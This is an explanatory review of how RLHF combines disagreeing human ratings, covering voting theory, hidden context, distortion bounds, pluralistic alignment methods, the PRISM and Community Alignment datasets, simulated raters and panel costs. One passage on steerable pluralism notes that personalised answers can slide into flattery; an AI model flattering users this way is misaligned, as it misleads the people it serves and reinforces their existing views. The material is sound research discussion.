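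The Borda count rewards insincere ratings too. If the fifty-five pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 45 per cent, C's rises to 50, and their favourite wins with 55. Numerical ratings have the same weakness when developers average them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By entering 0, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median is 6 either way, so using it removes the incentive to exaggerate. Contractors have little reason to rate insincerely, but an organised group of users who know that their ratings train the model might do so.

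### Context that the reward model never sees

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement among raters as one case of a larger problem they call hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a rating but is not among the reward model's inputs, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater had in mind, the date, or a momentary mistake of judgement.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from well-off families and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Those users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

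Suppose mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by one point for 80 per cent of the chatbot's users and raises it by twenty points for the other 20 per cent. Average satisfaction rises by 3.2 points, but the reward model scores the answer that mentions the grant 1.39 points below the one that omits it. Recruiting users who match the whole student population might not help, because low-income students could still be a minority.

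Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores put answers in the order of average satisfaction if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. The grant doesn't meet this condition because it matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

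*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every procedure for learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem of combining ratings that disagree by treating training as purely technical.

### What voting theory can settle

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision. Its first lesson for developers is that the choice of rule matters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three answers:

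| | 4 people | 4 people | 9 people | 4 people | 2 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

Three voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head results. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, which leaves B in first place.

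Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options must break at least one of a few reasonable conditions. The rule should work for any set of ballots, produce a consistent ranking, and place one option above another whenever everyone does. It should not let one person's ballot always decide the result, and it should order any two options only by how people rank those two. The Borda count breaks this last condition, which is why C could reverse the order of A and B.

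Developers can still ask which conditions a reward model meets. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested two. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, provided the reward model can express that ranking. In the care-home example, the majority's ranking is A, B, C, but the fitted scores give B, A, C.

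Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model, which adds up known features of an answer with learned weights, can fail both conditions under Bradley-Terry training. The failure of Pareto optimality is more surprising, because the Borda count always respects unanimity. It happens because the model has to use the same weights for every comparison. If all raters prefer one of two answers whose features differ only slightly, training may still choose weights that score the other answer higher, because those weights better fit comparisons with larger differences or more ratings.

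The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Large reward models also learn their own features, though Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the failure beyond linear models. Ge and colleagues designed an alternative rule for linear models that meets both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another method, which uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. Any solution to its second linear programme meets both conditions and two further ones about majorities.

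These guarantees cover the ranking of a fixed list of answers. A chatbot writes new answers, so a reward model that ranks the list perfectly could still push the chatbot towards answers the raters would have disliked.

### How much satisfaction a method can lose

Another way to judge a method is by how satisfied it leaves people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each answer gives each person a satisfaction u between 0 and 1. Person i prefers A to B with probability

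1 / (1 + exp(−η(u_i(A) − u_i(B))))

where η sets how reliably people pick the answer they like better. A method's distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable satisfaction.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

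D = (η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

when there are many possible answers, however many people take part. RLHF without the leash has a worst case somewhere between D and D².

| η | How often people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | D, the best any method can guarantee | D², the upper limit for RLHF without the leash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
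| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The more reliably people choose the better of two answers, the harder it is to learn from their choices how much better it is. A person who wavers between the answers shows that the difference is small, while a person who always picks the better one makes the same choice whether the difference is tiny or huge.

Suppose η is 5, and 9 per cent of people get a satisfaction of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 91 per cent get 0.04 from each of the other answers and nothing from the special one. Every comparison then splits almost 50 to 50. Nobody could pick out the special answer from such data, although its average satisfaction is about two and a half times that of any other answer.

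The leash can make RLHF much worse. If nearly every comparison involves some answer C, which the starting model hardly ever writes, the reward model learns about answers A and B mainly from how each fares against C, and may rank them in the wrong order. The leash keeps the trained model from switching to C, so it has to choose between A and B, the choice for which the scores are least reliable. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can grow exponentially with η in this case. Their construction depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model writes, and they leave open how large the distortion can get without one. A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of answers from the model it is about to train.

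Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee, D, with or without the leash. It learns how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, without reducing those preferences to a single score. Training is then a game between two versions of the model, each trained to write the answer people prefer, and the goal is a mix of answers that no rival mix would beat on average. In the care-home example with three answers, the method always gives A. With the 23 ballots, where every answer loses to another, it gives A about 27 per cent of the time, B 64 per cent and C 9 per cent.

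Nash learning doesn't help the forty raters who strongly prefer B in the first example. A wins the only comparison, so without the leash the model always gives A. The guarantee limits the worst-case loss of satisfaction, but it doesn't protect a minority in every case. All these bounds also concern average satisfaction, which assumes that the scale means the same for everyone, and ratings can't establish that one person's 0.8 equals another's.

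Asking each rater for a second comparison could help as much as a better method of combining ratings. When raters split evenly on one pair, they may be indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong opposing preferences. A second comparison from each person helps to distinguish these cases, because people with strong preferences will give answers that fit together, unlike people who are indifferent. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preference types in a population. A developer can then optimise for whatever it thinks is fair, such as an outcome that moderately satisfies everyone over one that delights half and disappoints the rest. This requires storing a rater ID with each comparison, which most public preference datasets lack.

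The common practice of taking a majority vote on each pair before training discards information about how raters disagreed and treats a 60 to 40 split as unanimous. Ali and colleagues, for instance, reduced toxicity more by training on every rating than by training on the majority vote.

### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores. In the simpler version, the reward model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every answer and predicts

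P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts both numbers to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. An answer that sometimes beats excellent rivals and sometimes loses to poor ones ends up with a large σ. A second version learns a separate probability for each of several possible scores.

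One test of the method used Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. In the first version of the method, differences between answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The method had therefore detected the conflict without labels showing which raters had used which criterion.

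The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. In the table, "low end" means they judged each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range of scores.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
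| First version, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| First version, low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Second version, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Second version, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range did not help by itself, because both versions did worse than the ordinary reward model when judged by their means. The improvement came from being cautious. The experiment also did not train a chatbot on the reward model.

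This kind of caution suits requests for instructions for making a weapon, where one serious objection is reason enough to refuse. In the care-home question, it would give a low score to any clear recommendation, since some people would strongly object to each. It also can't solve the problem in the grant example, because an 80 to 20 split looks the same whether the 20 per cent care a lot or a little.

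Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires the developer to state whose judgement counts. A model first learns to predict how each individual rater would judge any item. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, such as twelve people, six of whom have nursed a parent. The system draws raters who match, predicts their verdicts and combines them, repeating the draw to reduce the effect of chance. In a test on toxic online comments, practitioners chose their own juries, and their choices changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

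That figure measures how much the choice of jury matters. It doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, since the method assumes that no neutral standard exists. The method is weakest at predicting individual verdicts, because raters' demographics explain so little of how they rate. Conitzer and colleagues propose something similar for chatbots, though they report no experiment. A model would predict how each member of a simulated, representative population would rate an answer, and an openly stated voting rule would combine the predictions.

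Variational preference learning, from Poddar and colleagues in 2024, tries to infer what kind of rater a person is from a handful of their past choices. One network summarises those choices as a short list of numbers, with an uncertainty for each. The reward model scores answers using both the text and that summary. Training fits the two networks together and penalises summaries far from a common starting distribution, which discourages the system from memorising individuals. In the college example, if a student had picked answers about loans and fees, the model would give higher scores to answers that mention the grant, even though nobody had recorded the family's income.

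The method predicted people's choices more accurately than a single shared reward model, both in simulated robot tasks and on language data with conflicting preferences. But researchers had largely built those conflicts into the data, so the types of user were probably easier to tell apart than real people are. A new user also has no past choices, so the chatbot has to ask some questions first or fall back on an average, and the average caused the harm in the college example.

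Chakraborty and colleagues, also in 2024, aimed directly at the group that does worst. Their algorithm, MaxMin-RLHF, alternates between sorting raters into groups by how they choose and fitting a reward model to each group. It then trains the language model to maximise

the lowest of the groups' average rewards

In the paper's experiments, this raised the minority group's win rate by more than 33 per cent over ordinary RLHF, without making the majority worse off.

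Ratings alone don't show which group is worst off, because one group's scores can't be compared directly with another's. Only the gaps between a group's scores mean anything, so adding ten points to all of them doesn't change the preferences they represent, but it can make another group look worst off. A group that chooses very consistently also gets wider gaps between its scores, so it appears to have more at stake. The developer has to set a common scale by some other means, and that decision can determine which group is protected.

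A simpler option avoids ranking the groups. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models so that the share of models scoring A above B matches the share of raters who prefer A. If 60 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B, a set of five models would contain three that score A higher and two that score B higher. Each model is internally consistent, and the developer can later present several of the resulting answers, pick one to suit the user, or choose one at random.

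### Subtracting a bias and weighting groups

Some shared preferences are ones that a developer would rather remove. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extend direct preference optimisation so that each rater k has a bias θ_k towards answers with some declared feature, such as being long. The chance that rater k prefers A to B becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B))))

where δ is 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without it. When both answers have the feature, the bias cancels out, so those comparisons reveal quality alone. When a long answer beats a short one, training attributes part of the win to the rater's taste for length and learns less from it.

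Ferrara and colleagues tested this with a known bias. They signed answers with first names that suggest a sex and a race, and had 60 simulated raters favour some names over others. After ordinary DPO, a model that had used the names evenly gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96. The adjusted method removed 81 to 95 per cent of that shift. With 227 real raters and about 31,000 choices, it removed roughly half of the length that DPO had added to answers, without reducing their judged quality.

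The method cannot detect when a preference shared by all raters is a bias. If every rater leans towards long answers, the data look the same whether long answers are better or the raters are all biased. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the ratings determine how raters' biases differ from one another but not their average level. The developer sets that level, either by keeping the feature as common as it was in the starting model or by naming a target. For names at the end of an answer, the right target is fairly obvious. If someone declared "appeals to family duty" to be the feature, the same calculation would remove a value the raters sincerely hold.

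Other methods combine views when the model answers, without changing its training. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a survey question and a country. A language model picks the characteristics that matter for the question, such as religion or education, and the system forms groups from public statistics. For each group, a model writes several different perspectives and predicts how a person with each perspective would answer. The system averages the predictions within each group and then across groups.

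The method was tested on nearly 29,000 question-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA and compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities. The score is the Jensen-Shannon distance between predicted and real answers, where lower is better.

| Model | Modular Pluralism | New method, groups weighted by size | New method, groups weighted equally |
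|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi 3.5 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

The new method clearly beats the old one, but oddly, equal weights do slightly better than weights based on population. Weighting by size would reproduce the national result exactly if the predictions for each group and the group sizes were right. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for the larger groups, and equal weighting reduces those groups' influence. The sizes are also approximate, because the system multiplies separate statistics as if age, religion and education were unrelated. Equal weighting therefore compensates for faulty predictions by small models, which gives a developer with real raters no reason to ignore group sizes.

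### Three aims that go by the name of pluralism

The methods that researchers call pluralistic alignment serve different aims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three. Overton pluralism means showing the range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as open to discussion. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a chosen perspective. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the target population would.

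For the man asking about his father, showing the range of opinions is usually best. He hasn't said what he believes about family duty, and he can weigh the case for each option against facts that only he knows. But the answer will be longer and may not help a tired carer decide. Somebody also has to choose which positions are reasonable enough to include, and giving each equal space can suggest that opinion is evenly divided when it is not. On a question of fact, such as whether a drug is safe with alcohol, a range of opinions would be misleading.

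Steering suits a user who has already chosen a standpoint, such as someone who wants advice consistent with his religion. Mona, the hypothetical Egyptian woman caring for her father, could get help with caring for him at home without having to defend the idea. But steering requires information about the user, which people may not want to give. If the model guesses the standpoint from a name or a country, it may answer with a stereotype. Steering can also become flattery, and Halpern and colleagues note calls to limit personalisation because it may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

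Matching the spread of opinion in a population is the right aim for simulating a survey. It can also help with creative work, where a model that always returns its highest-scoring idea is tiresome. But it is a poor way to give advice. If 60 per cent of people favour caring for a father at home, the model would recommend home care to 60 users in every 100 and advise the other 40 against it, regardless of their own fathers' circumstances.

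Training can also easily achieve this aim by accident, or go further towards it than intended. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 1 instead of 0.1, the optimal model reproduces the raters' split exactly, so when 60% of raters prefer one answer, the model gives that answer 60% of the time. The model reproduces raters' mistakes in the same way as their values. If hurried raters pick the answer with the wrong drug name one time in ten, the model will give that answer one time in ten.

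A model can match the overall figure for a population and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall figure of 50 per cent right. A developer that claims success therefore has to say which aim it has met and which people it checked the model against.

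Research has concentrated on the second and third aims, steering and matching a population. Wu and Bodhwani's review sorts 29 papers into 38 entries by aim and by whose views they used. Sixteen entries concern steering, eighteen matching a population, and only four showing a range. The review's strict inclusion rules affect these counts, but the shortage of work on showing a range matters because most open requests for advice seem to need a range of views.

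### When a minority wants something harmful

Methods that protect minority preferences can also protect harmful ones. Suppose the father shouts at night, and 3 per cent of raters prefer an answer that tells the son to lock him in his room. A model that matched the population would give that advice to 3 users in every 100. MaxMin-RLHF could do more damage if its algorithm sorted those raters into a group of their own, because their low reward would pull the model towards the answer they like. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be "quite dangerous" to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

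Averaging satisfaction lets a small group outweigh everyone else if its members claim to care intensely enough. Raters who know that intensity counts have a reason to exaggerate it.

Developers can reduce the risk by fixing some limits first and applying pluralism only within them. The panel could disagree freely about care homes, while a separate rule, based on evidence about harm, excludes advice to lock up a father with dementia. However, whoever writes such a rule can also exclude views that are merely unpopular. It helps to ask who would bear the consequences. A preference for frank answers over gentle ones mostly affects the user who holds it, but locking up the father would harm someone who was not on the panel.

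The same check applies to majorities. Most of the students in the college example would rather not read about the grant, but leaving it out would save each of them a few lines of reading and cause someone else to miss out on an education.

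## Collecting ratings from larger and more varied populations

No method of combining ratings can recover the views of people who weren't asked, or preferences between answers that no rater saw. A developer that wants to represent more people has to decide which people it can reach, which languages and topics to cover, which candidate answers to show, and how much to pay raters. The papers on two public datasets, PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment, document these decisions in detail, including the ones that went badly.

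### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 from the English-speaking workers on the recruitment site Prolific. Prolific could match samples to census figures on age, sex and ethnicity only in the United States and the United Kingdom, so they took about 300 people from each. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of people and balanced men and women where possible. Without the quotas, Europeans and North Americans would have filled most of the places.

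The participants, who were born in 75 countries, first answered questions about their background and how an AI should behave. They then held about six conversations each. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to them, and two had to be about something people in their community would disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the participant's favourite model, which gave two answers to rate at each later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations, of which 39 per cent were unrestricted, 31 per cent were about values and 30 per cent were about controversies.

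The guidance changed what people talked about. Open conversations tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture, while guided ones included religion, relationships, abortion and the Israel-Palestine conflict. A developer that lets raters choose their topics will therefore get less data on the subjects that divide people. Participants' backgrounds also affected their topics. Older people asked more about elections, and people from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. Still, people with different backgrounds often raised the same question. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even on such near-identical questions.

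### How the choice of people changed the best model

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others in the opening turns of conversations. Google's PaLM 2 came second overall but sixth among Americans. A small Llama 2 model fell from seventh place to fourteenth among participants from Asia, and a small Mistral model rose from fourteenth to seventh among those from Africa. Rankings also varied by topic. One model did well on controversial topics and badly in open conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

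Some of the regional differences may be noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models scored almost the same, so their order could easily change from one draw to the next. All the regions outside the US and the UK had about 900 participants between them, so several of the regional groups can't have been much larger than 100.

In a second experiment, Kirk and colleagues had random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people pick the model they rated highest on average, then measured how well that model suited the whole national sample. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a worse model. All-male samples tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. In the US data, samples of 100 white people picked models that suited the whole population better on average than those picked by mixed samples of 100, but suited people who were not white less well.

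Even the most popular model in the US sample was not most people's first choice. When it appeared with three others, people chose it at most 45 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. These experiments only selected among finished models, so they show that the makeup of a panel affects which model a company would pick, but they don't measure how much that makeup would change a model in training.

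PRISM is still far from representative of the world. Everyone in it reads English and does paid tasks online, and two rich countries supply about 40 per cent of the participants. Kirk and colleagues say the sample skews White, Western and educated, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised models that uses the data, describes a similar skew. The 33 other national studies averaged about 27 people each. Even a random sample of 27 would have a margin of error of 19 percentage points, so PRISM can't support claims about what most people in those countries want. An Egyptian who answers surveys in English on Prolific may also have little in common with Mona, the hypothetical carer in a small Egyptian town.

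The detail that makes PRISM useful also creates a privacy risk. Participants gave informed consent, and the published data replaces their names with codes. But the data links each person's profile to what they wrote about religion, politics or family, so someone who knows them might recognise them. Kirk and colleagues accept that some risk remains. They add that people who supply ratings don't usually share in the profits.

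### Candidate answers that are too alike

A varied panel is of limited use if all the answers it compares express the same values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who says he is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best of them, and the dataset won't show that she wanted something else.

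To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, had the polling company YouGov survey 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, sex, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60, such as asking for a wedding toast or for help talking to a parent, and chose among four answers to each. One answer was the normal output of Meta's Llama 3.3. Of the other three, two expressed opposite ends of a value dimension and one took a balanced position between them. For most requests, that dimension was one of the two axes of the World Values Survey's cultural map, either tradition against secular values or security (called "survival" in the survey) against self-expression.

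People varied widely on both axes, to a similar degree in every country. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41 per cent of people's scores were at least as secular as the least secular model's and at least as self-expressive as the least self-expressive model's.

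That figure leaves out every occasion on which somebody picked the normal Llama answer, so it does not show that the other 59 per cent disliked what models write. Americans picked the normal answer 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. Its popularity may have had little to do with values, since Llama did not have to make it fit a particular position. When Zhang and colleagues included these choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between tradition and secular values. The evidence that models offer too narrow a range is therefore strong, but it is less clear how much people mind.

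The narrow range has a large effect on what a dataset can record. Averaged across models, a set of four answers included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time. If q is the chance that any single answer is traditional, and is the same for every request, then

1 − (1 − q)⁴ = 0.15

which makes q about 4 per cent. A developer would have to show raters about 23 answers at a time to include a traditional one in 60 per cent of sets. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help, because an answer can vary in wording without varying in values.

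As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues have one model write all four answers together, told to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a security-minded answer from 30 to 53 per cent, although the instruction named neither value.

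Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the more varied sets made values easier to learn. They used three methods to create sets of candidate answers to the opening messages in PRISM. For each set, GPT-4o acted as a rater who always favours one value, and they trained Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the larger Llama model, after fine-tuning and DPO, expressed the favoured value better than the original did. A result of 50 per cent means that training made no difference.

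| Favoured value | One model, separate answers | 21 models, separate answers | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular values | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Security | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Drawing on 21 models barely helped, while one extra instruction to a single model helped a lot. The gains were smaller with some other training methods, particularly for secular values. GPT-4o chose the training answers and also marked the results, so the experiment shows that the varied sets carry a clearer signal about values. Zhang and colleagues did not ask religious or traditional people whether they preferred the trained models.

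The remedy has drawbacks too. Llama's output determines what counts as a diverse value, so an answer it generates as traditional may be a caricature that no traditional person would choose. In an earlier pilot with about 200 people in each country, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe a better answer when none of the options suited them, and a developer could add such answers to the candidates. The developer should also keep some normal answers in each set, because Gölz and colleagues' work on distortion implies that a reward model can become unreliable if raters mostly compare answers that the trained model would hardly ever write.

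### Whether all models really write the same things

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are in general, beyond the values they express. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. For 79 per cent of requests, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different companies' models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. This would explain why using 21 models helped Zhang and colleagues so little.

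Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity score of 0.8 is less striking than it sounds. They examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So some excess similarity remains, but much of the original effect arises because the answers respond to the same request.

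Nobody has compared the models' answers with people's, either. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers included a river, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity and might choose it just as often. Rewording the request reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. A better diversity score may reflect little more than new phrasing, so a developer that wants varied candidates should read a sample of the answers and check which values they express.

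### Recruiting raters in five countries

For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues used a data-labelling company to hire 3,603 people in the same five countries as the YouGov survey. These raters made 233,319 comparisons. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* mistakenly describes the dataset as coming from the survey's 15,000 respondents, who were a separate group. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with about 1 per cent in PRISM. For 2,582 requests, at least ten people rated the same answers, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. Raters explained 44 per cent of their choices in writing.

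Zhang and colleagues wanted raters to match each country's users of generative AI by age, sex, ethnicity and education, but recruitment fell short. In India, 69 per cent of the raters were men and 74 per cent were under 35. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by video call. France and Italy publish little or no data on ethnicity, so the researchers used immigration status or nationality instead. After a second round of recruitment, they could select 2,215 people who were roughly balanced on age, sex and ethnicity, but they gave up on balancing education.

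All raters had to know some English, which made education harder to balance. The rule existed because the instructions were in English and the company's auditors needed to read the raters' explanations. The Hindi comparisons therefore come only from Hindi speakers who can also write some English. Translated instructions and bilingual auditors would have cost more, but they would have let people who know no English take part.

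The dataset also has a gap in its topics. Raters could bring up anything in their own conversations, but for the shared requests, which were each rated by ten or more people, Zhang and colleagues told Llama to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. The dataset is therefore most useful for everyday matters such as travel and writing, and less useful for questions such as whether to move a father with dementia into a home.

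Paid raters may also have a chatbot answer for them, and a wide panel that did this would be no better than asking the chatbot directly. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot in which crowdworkers responded to three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use the results as a human baseline. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 raters for failing quality checks, and one of the grounds for removal was suspected use of AI to write explanations.

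*Rushes* (2026) records the choices people make while playing interactive stories. Its dataset contains 44,226 votes by 8,167 users of six AI-generated stories with images, video and narration. GPT-4o and GPT-5 predicted individual users' choices no better than simple rules based on which option was most popular. Players have less reason than paid raters to rush or to please a researcher. But a choice in a game shows what someone finds engaging, and a person who sends a character into danger for excitement isn't expressing a view on how anyone should live. The dataset also contains little information about each person, since users cast only about five votes on average.

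Companies may not be using these datasets in their products. Kirk and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both present theirs as resources for research. Zhang and colleagues did train models on particular values, but only as an experiment, and they do not recommend doing this for products. The large developers disclose so little about their raters that outsiders can't tell whether any leading assistant has learned from a panel this broad.

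### Simulated raters

A cheaper alternative is to have a language model simulate the raters. A developer could write 10,000 profiles, including one for a 50-year-old woman who cares for her father in a small Egyptian town, and ask a model to choose between answers as each person would. The developer would not need to recruit or pay raters, collect consent forms or hire translators, and could have the results the same day.

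These choices contain no new information about Egyptian women, because the model can only draw on what it learned in training. Suppose that 40 per cent of women in Mona's position would prefer an answer that suggests a nursing home, but the model picks that answer 70 per cent of the time when simulating them. A random sample of 100 real women would come within about 10 points of the true figure 95 per cent of the time. The 10,000 simulated women would give a figure of about 70 per cent, with a margin of error of less than one point. That figure would be wrong by 30 points, yet look far more precise than the real survey's. If the developer then trained a new model on the simulated choices, it would learn the mistake from data labelled as Egyptian opinion.

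Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating an invented persona as equivalent to a measured population. The danger grows as the persona becomes more detailed. If a survey has only a handful of respondents who share a given age, sex and religion, a careful analyst would report that the data cannot support an estimate, but a model will produce answers for that group as readily as for any other. Simulated people also tend to disagree with one another too little, and Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well on answers that divided people. Simulation is therefore likely to be weakest on the contested questions that a wider panel is supposed to inform.

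Real ratings can correct a simulation, but the result improves on the real ratings alone only if the simulation is already fairly good. The developer could ask 100 real women and their simulated counterparts the same question, and subtract the average gap from the simulated result. This removes the 30-point error, but the estimated gap has its own margin of error. If simulated raters match the real ones 60 per cent of the time, close to what Wang and colleagues' models achieved, the corrected result has a margin of 10.9 points, compared with 9.6 for the 100 real ratings alone. In this example, the match must exceed 67 per cent for the corrected result to have the smaller margin.

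Simulated raters are more useful for testing a procedure than for finding out what people want. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o as a judge because they needed a rater with known, fixed values to test whether the candidate answers let a model learn them. It didn't matter whether any real person held those values. A developer can also use simulated raters to find confusing instructions before paying human raters. But synthetic feedback shifts decisions from the people who supply data to the judging model and whoever writes its prompt, as *Reflections and New Directions* points out.

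### What three kinds of panel cost

PRISM paid raters £9 an hour (about $11.40 at the time) for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 for 1,500 people. For Community Alignment, the data-labelling company set rates between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on the rater's country and education. At PRISM's pace of about 19 rated turns in 70 minutes, Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons would have cost between $390,000 and $1.3 million in pay. The real figure may well be higher, since PRISM limited its models' answers to 50 words and asked raters to explain themselves only once per conversation.

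The next table applies these rates to three invented panels. It covers only raters' pay and leaves out platform fees, translation, training and auditing.

| | Expert panel | National sample | Five-country sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Time per person | 10 hours | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Rated turns | 3,300 | 29,000 | 146,000 |
| Pay at PRISM's rate | – | $20,000 | $100,000 |
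| Pay at $28 an hour | – | $49,000 | $245,000 |
| Pay at $90 an hour | $18,000 | $158,000 | $788,000 |
| Margin of error for each country, if random | Does not apply | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

Twenty experts cost about as much as 1,500 members of the public paid at PRISM's rate, and senior doctors would probably charge more than $90 an hour. For an assistant that advises on dementia care, the experts should check the drug doses and the signs that care at home has become unsafe. Twenty experts are far too few to represent the public's views on family duty. A national sample can represent those views for a product sold in one country, if recruitment reaches people who don't normally do online tasks.

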